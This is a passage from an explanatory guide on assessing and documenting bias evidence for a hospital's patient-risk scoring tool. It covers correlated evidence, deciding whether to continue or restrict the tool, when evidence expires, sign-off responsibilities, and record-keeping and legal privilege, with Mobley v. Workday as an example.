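Counting the three documents separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose a pass in the vendor's test has a likelihood ratio of 4. A committee that starts at even odds should then end at 4 to 1, or 80%. If it treated the documents as independent tests, it would multiply 4 × 4 × 4 and reach 64 to 1, or 98%. The certificate makes it less likely that the vendor invented or miscopied its figures, but it adds no data from new patients.

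Two separate tests can also share a weakness, which makes passing both weaker evidence that a tool is sound. Suppose each test passes 80% of sound tools and 20% of faulty ones. If their errors are independent, a sound tool has a 64% chance of passing both and a faulty one has a 4% chance, so the sound tool is 16 times as likely to pass both. But suppose both tests define high need by medical spending, and there is a 15% chance that this definition hides the gap in a faulty tool. Each test passes a faulty tool 80% of the time if the gap is hidden and 9.4% of the time if it isn't, which still averages 20%. A faulty tool now has about a 10% chance of passing both tests, and a sound tool is only about 6 times as likely to do so.

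The hospital can find such overlaps by tracing each figure back to the test, patients and definition behind it. Identical counts in two documents usually mean a common source. Documents support each other most when their likely errors have different causes. A table of flag rates might be wrong because patients are missing from it, and a review of case files might be wrong because the reader judged them poorly, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between two brochures.

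The hospital's own evidence also overlaps. Both production reviews use the same medical criteria, so an illness that the criteria miss would distort both. The comparison of the old and new arrangements uses the same 1,200 patients as the second review. Offering blood tests to a random sample of patients who rarely visit would be a more independent way to check whether the tool and the nurses had missed any who were ill.

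### The hospital's file, as a reviewer would judge it

The hospital's full claim is that it identified a risk to high-need Black patients and reduced the gap in flags to no more than 5 percentage points, without making white patients worse off. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Reason to believe it | Main evidence | Judgement | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital identified the risk | The signed claim, and a first review that found a gap of 12 points (5 to 19) | Shown | The criteria may miss untested illness |
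| It acted on a likely cause | Few past visits for 31 of 44 Black patients with low scores, against 40 of 160 white patients | Plausible | Some low scores have another cause |
| Staff carried out the check | A log in which nurses had read 60% of the records on their list | Partly shown | Nurses left 40% unread |
| The change reduced the gap | A reduction of 8.3 points (3 to 14) on the same patients | Shown | The result covers only six months |
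| White patients are no worse off | Sensitivity rose by 0.2 points (−1.4 to 1.8) | No sign of a fall | A small fall is possible |
| The gap is within 5 points | A second review that found a gap of 3 points (−3 to 9) | Not shown | The gap could be as large as 9 points |

A reviewer should accept that the hospital found the risk, acted on it and reduced it, but not the whole claim, because of the evidence in the last row. The second review gives the hospital some support. If the committee had considered every size of gap equally likely beforehand, the chance that the gap is within the limit would now be about 73%. That is useful for a decision but well short of the standard the committee chose.

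The vendor's documents add little. The card shows when the hospital had notice of a possible gap, and the contract's line about bias supports none of the six reasons. The hospital should still keep the consultancy's report, because a reviewer will ask why the consultancy found a gap of only 1 point when the hospital found 12. The two results don't contradict each other, because the consultancy tested an older version at other hospitals, and its sample was so small that the interval runs from about −11 to 14 points.

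The hospital can truthfully sign this statement: "We found a 12-point gap, introduced a check that reduced it by about 8 points, and have not yet shown that the remaining gap is within our 5-point limit." A regulator would probably find it more credible than "risk mitigated".

### Continue, restrict or stop

The committee has to decide what to do with the tool while the last question is still open. If it keeps using the tool and the true gap is 9 points, 18 of every 200 high-need Black patients will miss a flag that they would have received at the white patients' rate. If the gap is 3 points, six will.

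Stopping also has a drawback, because places in the programme would then depend on doctors' referrals. In the first six months, doctors referred 15% of the white and 9% of the Black high-need patients whom the tool had not flagged. The 9% represents only six people, and doctors might refer more patients if they knew there was no tool. But the committee has no evidence that referrals alone would be fairer. Stopping makes more sense when an error does severe harm, or when a gap stays above the limit after a serious attempt to fix it.

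Restricting a tool's use makes sense when a problem affects only some cases or sites. The hospital could use the tool only in clinics with enough nurses to read every record on the list, while the other clinics rely on referrals for now.

The committee decides that the hospital will keep using the tool, with monitoring. It pays for more nursing hours so that nurses can read every record, and schedules another review after nine months. If nurses still leave more than a tenth of the records unread after two months, the committee will restrict the tool to the clinics that can keep up. If the whole interval is above 5 points at the next review, the hospital will stop using the tool. The committee writes these conditions down now for the same reason it set its limit before the first test.

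### When evidence expires

Lee and colleagues want evidence to include dates and links to earlier versions, so that a reader can tell which system it describes. The hospital can list in advance which changes would make its own results out of date.

| Event | What expires | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Results that depend on the old version's scores | Runs saved patient records through the new version before it goes live |
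| New threshold | Flag rates at the old cut-off | Recalculates them from the logged scores |
| New population, such as patients from a clinic it takes over | The assumption that the results cover all its patients | Reviews the new patients separately |
| New use, such as ordering a waiting list | The match between the evidence and the decision | Writes a new claim and starts again |
| Change to the mitigation, such as fewer nurses | Results for the tool and the nurses together | Checks how many records nurses read, and repeats the review |

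A new threshold is the easiest change to deal with if the log contains every score and not just the flags. A new use takes the most work because it may involve a different harm and a different measure. Patients and record-keeping also change gradually, so the committee sets a date for the next review, which takes place even if none of these events occurs.

An expired result stays in the file. The first review doesn't cover version 4.0, but it remains evidence of what the hospital knew about version 3.2 and when.

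### Who signs, and what a small deployer can do

Each person should sign only for what they know. The analyst signs the figures, the head of nursing signs the account of how nurses carried out the check, and the medical director signs the decision to continue. NIST's *Measure*, US government guidance that is now under revision, recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. For a bought tool, the equivalent is someone outside the purchasing team.

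Each open doubt also needs a person responsible for it. *System Transparency Artefacts* describes risk registers in which each entry has a named person and an action to deal with the risk. Kaas and colleagues warn against giving this work to clinicians just because they are closest to the tool. Clinicians may not see its overall performance, and watching the software can distract them from the patient. If the hospital asks nurses to monitor the tool, it should free some of their time.

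A clinic with 30 high-need Black patients can't run the hospital's review. Even if it read all 30 records and found that the tool had missed none of the patients, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. But reading 30 records takes a day or two and could reveal an obvious fault, such as the tool giving no score to patients who have recently moved. The clinic can also write down its specific risk, ask the vendor for counts by group, name someone to receive complaints, and join other clinics in a shared test.

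The deployer should also record which risks it has not measured. NIST recommends documenting these risks and the reason for leaving them out. "We have too few patients to estimate the gap, and have asked four neighbouring clinics to pool data" is an acceptable entry. A small deployer can reasonably produce less evidence, but it should then make a narrower claim. If the possible harm is serious and nobody can supply a relevant test, the clinic may be better off not buying the tool.

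### Audits under legal privilege

An organisation that tests for bias may find it, and a claimant may later ask to see the results. American companies sometimes have lawyers run their bias tests so that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, keeps the results out of court. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, shows how well this can work and what the company gives up.

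Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. He and other applicants are suing Workday for discrimination based on race, age, disability and sex. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. On 9 March 2027, it will hear the request to run the case as a full class action, according to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026).

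In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the applicants' request for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests on Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, gives her reasons. Workday's lawyers had chosen and organised the test data, the purpose was legal advice rather than ordinary business, and Workday had not submitted the results to any regulator. Raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal legal thinking.

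The applicants argued that Workday had given up its privilege, partly because it advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes Beeler's ruling that mentioning "the mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. The applicants also pointed out that Workday had shown some test data to an external auditor, but that argument failed too. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the order in June.

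The privilege protects the tests only as long as Workday leaves them out of its defence. Workday had not argued in the case that they showed its tools to be unbiased. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who uses favourable conclusions to defend itself risks losing the privilege over the underlying data. An employer can learn from the fact sheet that Workday tests for bias, but not what the tests found, so the sheet is hardly better evidence than a general attestation.

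The hospital runs its reviews to meet a regulatory duty and expects to show them to the Office for Civil Rights, so they are unlikely to be privileged and would be of little use if they were. It can separately ask a lawyer how exposed it is to a lawsuit, and keep that advice confidential. Houston Harbaugh also recommends keeping the two kinds of testing apart, and doubts that a company could relabel a routine compliance test as legal advice after someone sues. If the lawyer finds that the tool misses Black patients, the hospital still has a problem to fix, because those patients need care whether or not a court sees the privileged analysis.

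Beeler's order concerns disclosure in one case, and another court could disagree. Privilege also doesn't cover every related record. Beeler ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring.

### Keeping records and handling trade secrets

The same order makes a deployer's own records more important. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday's contract says the customer owns that data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Yet Maatman and colleagues report that some of the organisations the applicants had approached told them to get the data from Workday. An employer that assumes its vendor is keeping the evidence may find that the vendor expects the employer to keep it.

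In its latest defence, in November 2026, Workday told the court that it had made none of the decisions the applicants challenge, and that each customer switches on and configures the features. The court has allowed the applicants to sue Workday as the employers' agent, but only over what Workday's own AI does, not over criteria an employer chose. Strydom advises employers to make sure they can show which features they turned on, what criteria they set and why.

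Deployers need to keep these records for years. The proposed classes in *Mobley* cover six years of applications, and the applicants accuse Workday of failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Time limits for claims vary by law and place, so no single retention period suits every deployer. A sensible rule is to keep the evidence until the time limit for claims over the last decision it covers has passed, and to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives. If patients have four years to sue and the hospital retires version 3.2 in 2028, it should keep that version's file until at least 2032.

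Records about race and illness are sensitive, so the hospital shouldn't keep every copy for that long. It can replace names with codes, store the key separately and delete duplicate extracts. It keeps the log, the signed plan, the analysis code and the counts, because nobody could check the results without them.

A vendor's trade secrets may limit who can read the file. The hospital can keep confidential material in a sealed annex that only a regulator or a named reviewer may open, and mark in the main file where something is missing and why. If the vendor won't disclose its test even on those terms, the hospital should judge the claim without that test. The hospital's own findings depend on its patients' records, the scores they received and what staff did next, none of which reveals how the model works. Before signing, the hospital should check that the contract lets it keep those scores.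 Without them, the analyst could not have compared the old and new arrangements on the same patients.
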